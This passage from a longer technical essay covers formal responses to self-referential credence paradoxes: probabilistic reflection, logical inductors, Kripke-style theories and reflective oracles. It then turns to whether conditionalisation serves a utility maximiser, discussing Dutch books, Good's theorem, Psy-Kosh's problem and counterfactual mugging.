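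One could follow Tarski's treatment of truth and replace the single notion of rational credence with a series of notions, each applying only to sentences that do not mention it or any later one. No single credence function would then behave normally across the whole language. One could also deny that "Z and Z" is equivalent to Z, as some unusual logics do, but few principles of logic are more obvious.

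The remaining option is to accept the contradiction and use a paraconsistent logic to contain it. Schechter shows that this does not help with a related paradox. For any claim X, he constructs a sentence C equivalent to "the rational credence in C equals the rational credence in 'C and X'". A similar principle of deference leads to a proof of C. The rational credence in C is then 1, so the rational credence in "C and X" is also 1, and so is the rational credence in X. Since X could be anything, the reasoner would have to be certain of every claim.

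For a working machine, rejecting the principle looks like the least demanding of the five options. Suppose we replace "the rational credence" in Z with "my credence", and the machine gives Z a credence of 0.001. Z is then false, because the credence is not 0. The machine is coherent as long as it gives the same credence to the claim that its credence in Z is 0. It breaks Schechter's principle and is very slightly wrong about itself, but no contradiction follows. This fits the earlier advice to reserve credence 0 for contradictions, provided that the machine also leaves a little room for error about its own credences.

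## Formal systems that stay coherent about themselves

A small doubt about its own credences was enough to protect the machine from Schechter's paradox. Several mathematical systems use this kind of doubt to guarantee consistency across every sentence in the machine's language, including the paradoxical ones. Each system gives up something different to do this.

### From truth to probability

Tarski's theorem explains why such a guarantee is hard to get. Write 'A' for the code number of a sentence A, and suppose that a system containing arithmetic has a formula True for which it can prove, for every A:

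True('A') if and only if A

The diagonal trick would then produce the liar sentence, and the system would contradict itself. So no consistent system with enough arithmetic can define truth for its own language.

The most popular response is a hierarchy of languages, like the series of notions of rational credence that might block Schechter's paradox. Campbell-Moore objects that a hierarchy of credences can't express ordinary claims like "Annie is certain that Billy has some non-extremal degrees of belief", because the claim covers Billy's beliefs at every level.

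Another response is to treat the liar sentence as undefined, meaning neither true nor false. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), this is unsatisfying because the language then cannot test whether a sentence is undefined. Many useful statements about the system also become undefined.

In their draft, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proposed a third response. A language can't contain its own truth predicate, but it can contain a symbol P for the machine's own credences, provided the machine's knowledge of them is slightly inexact.

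### The probabilistic reflection scheme

Ideally, the machine would be certain of a bound on its own credence exactly when the bound is correct. For every sentence A and all fractions a and b, this would mean:

a < P(A) < b if and only if P(a < P('A') < b) = 1

Outside the brackets, P(A) is the credence the machine actually has. Inside them, P('A') is the machine's own expression for that credence.

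This requirement is too strong, as *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* shows with a variant of the probabilistic liar. Let K be the sentence "my credence in K is less than 1". If the machine's credence in K is less than 1, the requirement makes it certain of this, so its credence in K is 1, a contradiction. If its credence in K is 1, it is certain that its credence is less than 1, and the requirement makes this true, which is also a contradiction.

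Christiano and his co-authors kept only one direction:

if a < P(A) < b, then P(a < P('A') < b) = 1

Under the probabilistic reflection scheme, a machine with credence 0.42 in rain must be certain that this credence is between 0.41 and 0.43, between 0.4199 and 0.4201, and so on, but it need not be certain that the credence is exactly 0.42. The scheme also prevents large mistakes, because the machine can give positive credence to the claim that P('A') is at least a and at most b only if P(A) is in that range.

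*Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, a 2013 announcement of the result, applies the scheme to the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." Call this sentence W. There are three cases:

1. If the machine's credence in W is below 0.3, it is certain of this. That makes it certain of W, so its credence is 1, which is a contradiction.
2. If its credence is above 0.3, it is certain of this too. That makes it certain that W is false, so its credence is 0, which is also a contradiction.
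3. If its credence is exactly 0.3, it is certain that the credence is between 0.2999 and 0.3001, and likewise for every other interval around 0.3. But each of these intervals extends to both sides of 0.3, so the machine can remain unsure whether its credence is below 0.3.

Only the third case is possible. The machine gives credence 0.3 to the claim that its credence in W is a tiny bit below 0.3, and credence 0.7 to the claim that it is not. These credences are coherent because W is equivalent to the first claim and also has credence 0.3. W is false, since the machine's credence in it is exactly 0.3.

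### Why such credences exist

Sentences can refer to the credences of other sentences, so solving W alone does not show that one assignment of credences can satisfy the scheme for all sentences at once. The general proof uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. Brouwer's theorem, which a logical inductor needs to set its prices, applies to continuous rules that assign a single point to each point. Kakutani's theorem also covers rules that assign a set of points to each point.

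The idea is easiest to see for W. Let x be the machine's actual credence in W, and suppose a coherent reasoner is certain of every correct open bound on x. The reasoner must assign W a credence of 1 if x is below 0.3 and 0 if x is above 0.3. If x is exactly 0.3, the reasoner can assign any credence from 0 to 1, because the bounds do not determine whether x is below 0.3.

Plotted against x, the acceptable credences form a horizontal line at height 1, a vertical drop at x = 0.3 and a horizontal line at height 0. The diagonal, where credence equals x, crosses the vertical part at 0.3. If the reasoner also had to know x exactly, the vertical part would disappear and the diagonal would pass through the gap.

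The full proof does the same with complete assignments of credences:

1. Take all coherent assignments that give credence 1 to the machine's axioms. There is at least one, any mixture of two of them is another, and the collection includes its own limits.
2. For each assignment Q in the collection, let f(Q) be the set of assignments that are certain of every correct open bound on Q. This set is never empty, because one can interpret the symbol P as standing for Q. It also contains all mixtures of its members.
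3. If a series of assignments approaches Q, and each has a partner in its own set f, then any limit of the partners is in f(Q). Open intervals are essential here. If a credence in Q is strictly between a and b, the corresponding credences in assignments close enough to Q are too.
4. By Kakutani's theorem, some assignment P is a member of f(P). This P is certain of every correct open bound on itself.

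The scheme describes credences at a single moment, but it still holds after conditionalisation. Suppose the machine learns E, to which it had given positive credence. Its new credence in A is the old P(A and E) divided by the old P(E). The machine already knew both numbers to within any margin, so it can bound their ratio as tightly as it likes. It keeps these bounds after learning E, because conditionalising never removes a certainty. So the scheme holds for the new credences, provided that "my credence" now refers to them.

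### What the scheme costs

The proof shows that suitable credences exist but not how to calculate them. They are also logically omniscient, so no program could compute them exactly.

A second drawback is that the machine loses exact knowledge of its own credences, which is more serious for K than for W. The scheme forces the machine's credence in K to be 1, because any lower credence would make the machine certain of K. The machine is therefore wrongly certain that its credence in K is less than 1. The scheme also makes it certain that this credence is above 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on.

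No ordinary number is below 1 and above all of these. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* proves that every coherent assignment satisfying the scheme must therefore give probability 0 to the standard models, in which the whole numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on. The machine puts all its probability on non-standard models, which also contain infinitely large whole numbers, and hence fractions infinitesimally below 1. These models satisfy the axioms of arithmetic, so the machine does not contradict itself, but it has ruled out the numbers the axioms were meant to describe. The proof requires countable additivity, which here means that a machine certain of each claim in an infinite list is certain of all of them together. The same post shows that a weaker, finitely additive kind of probability avoids the result.

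Campbell-Moore criticises a related defect. The machine can be certain that some whole number has a property while giving credence 0, for every n, to the claim that some number up to n has it. For K, the property of a number m could be that the machine's credence in K is less than 1 − 1/m. Ordinarily, one would expect the Gaifman condition to hold, meaning that the credence that such a number exists is the limit, as n grows, of the credences that there is one up to n.

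The machine also can't be certain that its credences are coherent and obey the scheme, even though they do. If it were certain, it could reason as follows: "If my credence in K were less than 1, I would be certain of this, so my credence in K would be 1. My credence in K must therefore be 1." But this makes K false, so the machine would give K credence 0. By the scheme, it would then be certain that its credence in K is less than 1, so its credence in K would be 1, which is a contradiction.

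According to *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence*, a machine that satisfies the scheme must give credence 0 to the combined claim that it is coherent and satisfies the scheme, because any positive credence leads to a contradiction. The post's author had hoped that a machine could learn to trust itself by repeatedly conditionalising on this claim. That cannot work, because conditionalising never raises a credence of 0. The machine whose designers ruled out a missing valve had the same problem, but here consistency requires the machine to rule out a true claim.

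This limits the use the researchers had in mind. They wanted an AI system to be able to rewrite its own code and trust the new version's mathematics as much as its own. The announcement says the scheme had not yet solved that problem.

### Paradox resistance in logical inductors

A logical inductor's credences are prices that no efficient trader can exploit without limit. A program can calculate these prices, so the inductor avoids the first drawback. On each day n, it faces a new probabilistic liar sentence, "my credence in this sentence on day n is below p", where p is a fixed fraction between 0 and 1.

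Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) state a paradox resistance theorem for these sentences in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*. Under this theorem, the machine's credence on day n in that day's sentence converges to p as n grows.

The traders' incentives explain why. Suppose p is 0.8 and the price is below 0.79 on infinitely many days. On each of those days the sentence is true, because the price is below 0.8. A trader can buy shares for less than 79 cents and wait for the theorem prover to confirm the price by rerunning the machine's algorithm, which makes each share worth $1. If the price is above 0.81 on infinitely many days, the sentences are false on those days, and a trader can sell worthless shares for more than 81 cents. If it limits its unsettled bets, the trader can repeat either strategy without risking an unlimited loss. The price must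 therefore eventually stay between 0.79 and 0.81, and the same argument works for any narrower interval around 0.8.

At a price of 0.7999, the sentence would be true and a trader would gain about 20 cents on each share it bought. But a trader's orders must vary continuously with the price. For example, a trader might order 1,000 × (0.8 − price) shares, buying below 0.8 and selling above it. This trader orders nothing at 0.8, so the machine can set that price and lose nothing.

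Garrabrant and colleagues compare the machine's position to that of someone whose friend has a precise brain scanner. The friend asks for the person's credence in the claim "you will assign probability <80% to this claim at precisely 10am tomorrow". Becoming very confident that the claim is true gives the person a reason to think it false, and vice versa. As 10am approaches, the person's credence moves so close to 80% that they can't tell which side of 80% the scanner will show, and they think there is about an 80% chance that it will be below.

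The machine is also accurate about its credences in other sentences. If a credence is inside or outside an interval by more than a small margin, the machine becomes nearly certain of that fact. Both the margin and the remaining doubt shrink to 0 over time. This resembles the probabilistic reflection scheme, which the machine only approaches.

Like the other guarantees for logical inductors, the paradox resistance theorem concerns only the long run. It also does not determine whether a given day's sentence is true, because that depends on which side of p the price falls, however small the difference. The machine can find out later by recalculating that day's price.

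Exact information about future credences can also cause trouble. We might want the machine to trust its later credences, in the sense that it has a credence of at least 0.8 in a sentence on the supposition that its later credence in that sentence will be above 0.8. This fails for the sentence "my later credence in this sentence will be below 0.8", because the supposition makes the sentence false. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a version of this self-trust that replaces the sharp threshold with a gradual one, so the machine has only imprecise information about its later credences.

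### Leaving some credences open

Campbell-Moore's Kripke-style theory builds up truth values in stages from a set of possible worlds and their probabilities, and it gives some sentences only a range of credences.

Suppose there are two worlds, each with probability 0.5, and a coin lands heads in only one of them. The first stage settles whether "the coin lands heads" is true in each world. The next stage settles sentences about the machine's credence in that sentence. "My credence in heads is at least 0.4" becomes true in both worlds, because the world where the coin lands heads has probability 0.5. A later stage can settle sentences about the machine's credence in this new sentence, and so on.

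The probabilistic liar G, "my credence in G is below 0.5", never gets a truth value in this process. G could become true only if it were already false in worlds with a total probability above 0.5, and false only if it were already true in worlds with a total probability of at least 0.5. Neither condition holds at the start, and no later stage changes this, so the credence in G keeps its range from 0 to 1.

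Unlike the probabilistic reflection scheme, the theory can keep the machine's ordinary understanding of the whole numbers, because it satisfies a suitable version of the Gaifman condition if the probabilities of the worlds are countably additive. Campbell-Moore also gives axioms from which one can derive everything that holds in the theory. However, they need the ω-rule, which lets one conclude that every whole number has a property after proving it separately for 0, 1, 2 and so on. A computer can't apply this rule, because it would have to check infinitely many premises one by one.

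Another approach is to state axioms for credences directly. Logicians call a notion of probability type-free if it applies to sentences about that same probability. *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability* considers two principles that look reasonable for such a notion:

- Factivity: if the credence in A is 1, then A is true.
- Necessitation: if one can prove A, then the credence in A is 1.

Factivity and Necessitation contradict each other, as K again shows. If the credence in K is 1, then by Factivity K is true, so the credence is less than 1. The credence must therefore be less than 1, which is what K states. This proves K, so by Necessitation the credence in K is 1.

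*Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability* (2022) calls this the Kaplan–Montague paradox and divides theories of truth into two families by the principle they reject. Theories like Harvey Friedman and Michael Sheard's reject Factivity, and those in the tradition of Kripke and Solomon Feferman reject Necessitation.

For credences, Factivity seems easier to give up than Necessitation. A machine can be certain of something false, for instance after conditionalising on a faulty gauge reading, but the probability axioms already require it to be certain of logical truths. The probabilistic reflection scheme also keeps Necessitation and gives up Factivity, since its machine is certain of every theorem and of the false sentence K.

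### Reflective oracles

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, replaced sentences with programs. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions a program could not answer by itself. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "is the probability that program M outputs 1 greater than p?" The program M may toss coins and consult the same oracle.

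The oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is less than p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

This last rule handles the liar paradox. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 0.3, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would never output 1, so the answer should have been no. If the oracle always answered no, the program would always output 1, so the answer should have been yes. The program's probability of outputting 1 must therefore be exactly 0.3, so the oracle answers yes 70% of the time and no 30%.

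The solution resembles the one for W, but here 0.3 is a real frequency, so a machine with credence 0.3 that the program will output 1 is exactly right. The reflection scheme, by contrast, gives W a credence of 0.3 even though W is false.

The proof that reflective oracles exist also uses Kakutani's theorem. A program can use such an oracle to estimate the output probabilities of any program, including itself, by asking whether a probability is above a chosen threshold. Each answer can halve the remaining range, so twenty questions narrow it to about one part in a million. The program can't test for exact equality, because the oracle may answer at random when the probability equals the threshold. If a program might run forever, the oracle assigns the missing probability to its possible outputs. For example, if a program outputs 1 with probability 0.2, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise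 never stops, the oracle assigns the output 1 a probability from 0.2 to 0.5.

Fallenstein and colleagues use a reflective oracle to let utility maximisers predict each other. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. If both players are programs that try to simulate each other, neither simulation ever finishes. Each can instead query the oracle about whether heads has a higher expected utility than tails. The only consistent result is that both choose heads or tails with equal probability. More generally, such machines always play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing only its own strategy.

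### Machines that predict themselves

The same method can help a machine that is unsure how it will act. Marcus Hutter's AIXI is a theoretical agent that learns about an unknown environment and plans its actions to maximise reward. Self-AIXI, a variant that Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, predicts its later actions with a model of its own behaviour instead of planning them. It then chooses the current action that looks best given those predictions.

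For this to work, the machine must give positive credence to the policy it actually follows. But that policy depends on the machine's predictions about itself, and Catt and colleagues did not construct a set of policies that includes it. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) proves that reflective oracles provide such a set. It contains every policy that a program with oracle access can follow, including a Self-AIXI policy, and the machine's model of itself gives each of them positive weight. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) solves the same problem with reflective oracles and with a new variant called the reflective universal inductor.

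These results show that the machine's beliefs about itself can be consistent, but not that Self-AIXI will learn to act optimally. That depends on a further technical condition, which nobody has established for any combination of policies and environments. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify the assumption that several independent players share one oracle. The assumption is more natural for a single machine that models both itself and its environment.

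*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) studies a machine that only makes predictions, using ordinary conditionalisation. The machine observes a sequence of 0s and 1s and considers every hypothesis that a program with access to the oracle can express. These hypotheses include the machine's own forecasts, so a hypothesis can refer to what the machine will predict.

Such hypotheses help Kusum's predictor learn partial rules. Suppose each bit in an even position copies the bit before it, while an opponent chooses the other bits. Solomonoff's original predictor can fail to learn this rule, because it has no good hypothesis about the opponent. Kusum's predictor can use a hypothesis that follows the rule for even positions and copies the predictor's own forecasts everywhere else. This hypothesis does better than the predictor whenever the predictor's forecasts depart from the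 rule, so its forecasts for the even positions approach certainty.

Kusum's bound on the predictor's errors also shows how conditionalisation handles a repeated liar. Suppose that before each bit, a program queries the oracle on whether the machine's credence in a 1 is above 0.5, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Any forecast other than 0.5 differs from the true probability by more than 0.5. If the machine starts with a credence of one in a million that this program generates the bits, the bound implies that it will make fewer than 28 such forecasts on average. After the last of these, it always forecasts 0.5, a stable credence it reaches by conditionalising alone.

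The predictor is also calibrated on every sequence. If it makes enough forecasts in some range, such as 0.6 to 0.7, the proportion of 1s among those bits approaches that range. Logical inductors have a similar guarantee, but convergence requires feedback on their earlier predictions. Kusum's predictor always gets this feedback because it sees each bit before it forecasts the next.

No ordinary program can implement a reflective oracle. The best available result is that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce approximations that converge to the oracle's answers but can't compute how close they are. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes this as a major advantage, since a program could start with a rough approximation to a reflective version of AIXI and keep improving it. The paper also notes a serious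 limitation, which is that the theory still assumes unlimited computing power.

### What each system gives up

The systems respond differently to a sentence or program that concerns its own probability and has a threshold of 0.3:

| System | Response to the paradox | What it gives up | Can a program compute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic reflection scheme | credence of exactly 0.3 | exact self-knowledge, trust in its own scheme, and the standard whole numbers | no |
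| Logical inductor | credence that converges to 0.3 | guarantees at any particular time | yes, but far too slowly to use |
| Kripke-style theory | a range from 0 to 1 | a single credence for every sentence, and some probability axioms | no |
| Reflective oracle | output of 1 with probability 0.3 | definite answers at exact thresholds | only in the limit |

None of these systems gives the machine both a single credence in the paradoxical sentence and exact, certain knowledge of that credence. For a machine that must run on a computer, the logical inductor is the closest to a working design, although it does not update its prices by conditionalisation. Kusum's predictor does conditionalise, but it needs an oracle that a computer can only approximate.

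## Whether updating serves a utility maximiser over time

Kusum's predictor only has to forecast the next bit. A machine with a utility-maximising controller also acts on its credences, and a choice that looks good today may turn out badly if those credences change tomorrow. Two results favour conditionalisation over other update rules. A bookmaker can exploit a machine that plans to update in any other way, and a machine that conditionalises never expects to lose by looking at free evidence. Both results rest on assumptions, and when these fail, updating can work against the machine's plans.

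### A Dutch book over time

Suppose a machine looks after a pump and will receive a test result at noon. Its credence that the result will be positive is 0.5, and its credence that the pump is faulty, given a positive result, is 0.8. Conditionalisation would move it to 0.8 after a positive result, but its designers wanted it to be cautious and programmed it to move only to 0.6. A bookmaker who knows this can offer three bets:

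1. In the morning, the machine pays 80 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the pump is faulty. If the test is negative, the bookmaker cancels the ticket and refunds the price.
2. Also in the morning, the machine pays 10 cents for a ticket worth 20 cents if the test is positive.
3. If the test is positive, the bookmaker buys back the first ticket at noon for 60 cents.

Each bet is fair by the machine's credences when it accepts the bet. After a negative result, the machine gets its 80 cents back but loses the 10 cents it paid for the second ticket. After a positive result, it loses 20 cents on the first ticket and gains 10 cents on the second. It is 10 cents poorer in both cases, whether or not the pump is faulty.

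The loss on a $1 ticket is the credence in the evidence multiplied by the gap between the credence conditionalisation requires and the one the machine adopts, here 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.1. If the machine's rule gives too high a credence instead, the bookmaker takes the other side of each bet. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who gave the evidence a credence of 0.2 moves to 0.6 when conditionalisation requires 0.5, and loses 2 cents.

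Paul Teller published this argument in 1973 and credited it to David Lewis. Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, says it assumes that exactly one of the possible pieces of evidence will turn out true and that the agent cannot mistake which one it received. The bookmaker also needs to know the updating rule beforehand. *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* points out that someone who adopts new credences when the evidence arrives, without following a rule fixed in advance, is not open to this kind of Dutch book. A person might escape that way, but a program's rule is usually in its code, where the bookmaker can read it.

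Isaac Levi and Patrick Maher objected that an agent would foresee the trap and refuse the morning bets. The machine would then turn down bets it considers fair, because it knows what it will do at noon. David Christensen objected that credences held at different times need not fit together, just as two people's credences need not. Briggs replies that inference and planning require more agreement between an agent's earlier and later selves than between strangers. This reply is persuasive for a machine that must carry out a plan over several days.

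### Why free evidence helps

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence never lowers the expected utility of an agent who conditionalises. Frank Ramsey had sketched the result in an unpublished note. In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Torsell (2024) identifies a 1931 paper by Hosiasson as another forerunner.

This example uses the same pump and assumes that the machine's credence in a fault is 0.1 if the test is negative. Replacing the pump has a utility of −30. Keeping it has a utility of −100 if it is faulty and 0 if it is sound. Each entry in the two middle columns of the table below is the probability of the test result multiplied by the expected utility of the action given that result.

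| Action | Positive test | Negative test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the pump | −40 | −5 | −45 |
| Replace the pump | −15 | −15 | −30 |
| Best action for each result | −15 | −5 | −20 |

Without the test, the machine should replace the pump, for an expected utility of −30. With the test, it replaces the pump only after a positive result and expects −20. Writing g(k, j) for the entry for result k and action j, Good's theorem comes down to an inequality:

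sum over k of [max over j of g(k, j)] ≥ max over j of [sum over k of g(k, j)]

The machine chooses an action separately for each result on the left, and one action for all results on the right. Choosing separately cannot be worse, because the machine can still pick the same action every time. It is better whenever some result would change the choice.

Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, spells out what the proof assumes:

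- The evidence costs nothing.
- Gathering it does not change the relevant facts or the available actions. Skyrms's counterexample comes from an Abbott and Costello film, in which Costello makes sure that a match is dry by lighting it.
- The agent is certain that it will conditionalise on the result.
- The agent is certain that it will then choose the action with the highest expected utility.
- The agent's own action is not evidence about the facts that determine the outcome.

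A machine that breaks the third assumption can be worse off with the test than without it. Suppose a programming error makes it lower its credence in a fault to 0.2 after a positive result. It will then keep the pump whatever the test shows, which has an expected utility of −45 by its morning credences. It would do better to ignore the test and replace the pump.

The proof also requires a single credence for each claim. In *Can free evidence be bad?*, Bradley and Steele show that the theorem does not extend to agents with imprecise credences, given the plausible existing decision rules for such agents. This is another drawback of using a range of credences for the probabilistic liar.

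Researchers disagree about how widely Good's theorem applies. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls its general conclusion "clearly false". A common defence is that the supposed exceptions all involve a hidden cost of learning, a claim Wheeler describes as Bayesian lore in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow instead advise making one's action depend on the answer to a question. On their account, looking at the answer before acting is rational only when it is a way of doing that.

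Skyrms also extends the theorem to changes of credence that come from thought alone. If the machine's credence in a fault is x, its best available expected utility is the larger of −100x and −30. This is −10 when x is 0.1 and −30 when x is 0.8. The average of these two values is −20, but the value at the average credence, 0.45, is −30. A graph of the best expected utility against credence never bends downwards, so the average over several later credences is at least as high as the value at their average. The machine therefore expects to gain, or at least not to lose, from any process that does not itself reduce utility and whose possible results average out to its present credence. That process could be an afternoon spent searching for a proof, provided that the machine trusts the credences it will have at the end.

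### Trusting future credences

Van Fraassen's Reflection is a principle about this kind of trust. With P₀ for present credences and P₁ for later ones, it requires

P₀(A given that P₁(A) = r) = r

It follows that a present credence should equal the average of the possible later credences, weighted by how likely they are. In the pump example, the conditionalising machine's morning credence in a fault is 0.45, which is the average of its two equally likely noon credences, 0.8 and 0.1. The cautious machine will end at 0.6 or 0.1, which average 0.35, so it can predict in the morning that it will underestimate the danger on average. Van Fraassen defended the principle in 1984 with the same Dutch book as before, using "my later credence will be r" as the evidence.

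But in many cases it seems foolish to trust one's later credences. In an example from William Talbott, you are eating spaghetti and know that you will later forget tonight's dinner. You will remember only that you have spaghetti one night in ten, so your later credence that you ate it tonight will be 0.1. Reflection would require a credence of 0.1 now, even though the spaghetti is in front of you. In Christensen's example, you know you are about to take a drug that makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms, but that future confidence gives you no reason to believe it now.

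Forgetting is normal for machines too, because their memory is limited. In *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered*, Halpern (2018) proves that a general form of Reflection holds for agents that never forget anything and always know what time it is. An agent violates Reflection if it sees a coin land heads and knows that in a year it will remember only that someone tossed a coin. It is certain of heads now, but its credence will be 1/2 then.

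Not knowing the time causes separate difficulties. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, researchers put someone to sleep and wake her once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, giving her a drug that makes her forget each waking. Some philosophers hold that when she wakes, her credence in heads should still be 1/2. Adam Elga argued for 1/3, since in a long series of trials only a third of the wakings would follow heads. If Elga is right, she knows before the experiment that her credence will drop from 1/2 to 1/3 whatever happens, which violates Reflection. Halpern argues that the main difficulty is her uncertainty about the time, since the same difficulty arises for an agent who forgets nothing but cannot tell how long it has been waiting. A program with no clock is in a similar position when someone pauses and restarts it.

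Briggs proves that agents who are certain of their own present credences must obey Reflection if they are also certain that they will conditionalise and that their evidence will be true. The spaghetti eater and the drug taker are not certain of this, so the proof does not apply to them. The proof also does not cover every sentence about one's own credences, since no coherent machine can know with certainty what its credence in the probabilistic liar is.

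For agents who expect to make mistakes, Briggs subtracts the expected error from r, the later credence. Suppose you are 90% sure that a magician knows how a fair coin landed, and he is so persuasive that you will be certain of whatever he tells you. If he announces heads, the chance that he is right is 0.95, which is the 0.9 chance that he knows plus the 0.05 chance that he doesn't know but guesses correctly. Your later credence in heads will be 1 and the expected error is 0.05, so your present credence in heads, supposing that you will become certain of it, should be 0.95.

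A forgetful machine still loses money to a bookmaker. Today, having just seen a coin land heads, it will pay $1 for a ticket worth $1 if the coin landed heads. After forgetting the result, it will sell the ticket for 50 cents. Briggs regards this as a sign of self-doubt, not incoherence. The machine should write down the result or stop its later self from trading, rather than lower today's credence to 0.5, because today's credence is correct. An agent can therefore have good reason to restrict what it does later. The question is whether this could also be true of a machine that never forgets and always conditionalises.

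### Psy-Kosh's problem

*Solve Psy-Kosh's non-anthropic problem* presents a case, named after the forum user who devised it, in which updating seems to upset a good plan. Ten people who all want a charity to receive as much as possible go into separate rooms, and an organiser tosses a fair coin. On heads, the organiser makes one of them a decider, chosen at random. On tails, nine of them become deciders. Everyone learns only their own status, and each decider then says yes or no. The organiser donates these amounts:

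| Answers | Heads (one decider) | Tails (nine deciders) |
|---|---|---|
| All yes | $100 | $1,000 |
| All no | $700 | $700 |
| Mixed | impossible | $0 |

Ten machines run the same program, and a fair coin toss makes one of them a decider on heads and nine of them deciders on tails. All the deciders give the same answer. Yes earns $1,000 on tails and $100 on heads, while no earns $700 either way. Before the toss, a program that says yes is worth 0.5 × 1,000 + 0.5 × 100 = $550, and one that says no is worth $700. A machine that then learns it is a decider raises its credence in tails to 0.9, because this was nine times as likely on tails as on heads. It now values yes at 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 100 = $910 and no at $700. Every decider reasons this way, so they all say yes, which was the plan worth only $550 before the toss.

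Many readers of the puzzle accept the update and think the mistake is in the payoffs. The $910 is the correct average for cases where this machine is a decider. But the same program also determines the donation when this machine is not a decider, because the other machines run it too. In those cases the probability of heads is 0.9, so saying yes is worth only 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 1,000 = $190. Since each machine is a decider half the time, the overall average is ($910 + $190) / 2, which is $550 again.

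Another way to correct the count is to treat each decider as responsible for only a ninth of the donation on tails. Saying yes is then worth 0.9 × 1,000/9 + 0.1 × 100 = $110 to a decider, and saying no is worth 0.9 × 700/9 + 0.1 × 700 = $140. These are in the same ratio as $550 and $700, so the updated credences support the original plan.

If the deciders are independent people, each should treat the others' answers as given. Suppose all ten have agreed to say no. A decider who says yes instead raises nothing on tails and only $100 on heads, so saying yes is worth 0.1 × $100 = $10, compared with $700 for no. If all ten had agreed to say yes, saying yes would be worth $910 and saying no only $70. A decider who updates therefore has reason to keep whichever agreement is in place, and only the calculation from before the toss shows which agreement is better.

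The puzzle is a simplified version of one that Eliezer Yudkowsky published in 2009, which uses an unknown binary digit of π instead of a coin and has copies of one person as the deciders. According to Ape in the coat (2023), in *Anthropical Paradoxes are Paradoxes of Probability Theory*, the copies value a bet at −$20 beforehand, but it seems to be worth +$5.60 to each copy that wakes in a green room. Psy-Kosh's version shows that the conflict does not depend on copying anyone. In *Anthropic Decision Theory*, Armstrong looks for the right decision in such problems instead of the right probability. He claims only that following his theory secures certain gains, not that it is the ideal one.

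### Counterfactual mugging

Counting the payoffs more carefully does not help in counterfactual mugging, which involves only one machine. *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* describes a reliable predictor called Omega that tosses a fair coin. On tails, Omega asks the machine for $100. On heads, Omega gives the machine $10,000, but only if the machine would have paid the $100 on tails.

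Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing has an expected value of zero. When the coin lands tails, the machine conditionalises and its credence in heads falls to 0. Paying now costs $100 and brings no benefit, so the machine refuses. Omega can predict this, so such a machine receives nothing on heads either.

The Omega case violates an assumption of Good's theorem, so it is not a counterexample. The theorem assumes that the news changes only what the machine knows, but Omega's payment also depends on how the machine would respond to the news. Defenders of the theorem would call this a hidden cost of learning.

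One response is that the machine should commit in advance to paying. Before the toss, even an updating machine prefers the policy of paying, and if it can rewrite its own program, it will make sure that it pays. This requires no new theory of rationality, but the machine must foresee the offer and be able to restrict its later self. If it first hears of Omega after the coin has landed, it is too late to commit, and on this view it should refuse to pay.

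The alternative is updateless choice, in which the machine always follows the policy that looked best by the credences it had before any evidence arrived. Its actions can still depend on what it observes, because a policy fixes an action for every observation. In the pump example, the best of the four policies is to replace the pump after a positive test and keep it after a negative one, which is also what the updating machine does. The two methods agree whenever the payoff after each observation depends only on what the machine does after that observation, because it can then find the best policy one observation at a time. Counterfactual mugging does not meet this condition, because the payoff on heads depends on what the machine does on tails.

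An updateless machine hands over $100 for the sake of a possibility that it knows did not happen. This is easier to defend in a symmetrical version of the game, where Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, and then pays $10,000 if it predicts that the machine would also have paid on the other result. A machine that pays on both results gains $9,900 for certain, while a machine that updates and refuses gets nothing.

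No policy is best in every possible world, though. If another predictor punished machines for being willing to pay Omega, that willingness could be a disadvantage. The case for updateless choice therefore depends on which predictors the machine is likely to meet.

Perhaps the machine should also pay because it has updated wrongly. If Omega predicts by running a simulation, a machine that observes tails may be the real one, after the coin landed tails, or a simulated one that Omega is running after the coin landed heads. If it gives each possibility a credence of 0.5 and cares about the real machine's money, paying is again worth $4,950. This explanation keeps conditionalisation, but it works only if the machine could not tell the predictor's simulation from reality.

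### A digit of π in place of the coin

Suppose Omega now uses the 10,000th decimal digit of π. The digit is 8, which is even, so Omega asks for the $100. If it had been odd, Omega would have paid $10,000 to a machine that would have paid the $100 on an even digit. Before calculating the digit, a machine gives each case a credence of about 0.5 and prefers to commit to paying. After calculating it, the machine knows that an odd digit was never possible.

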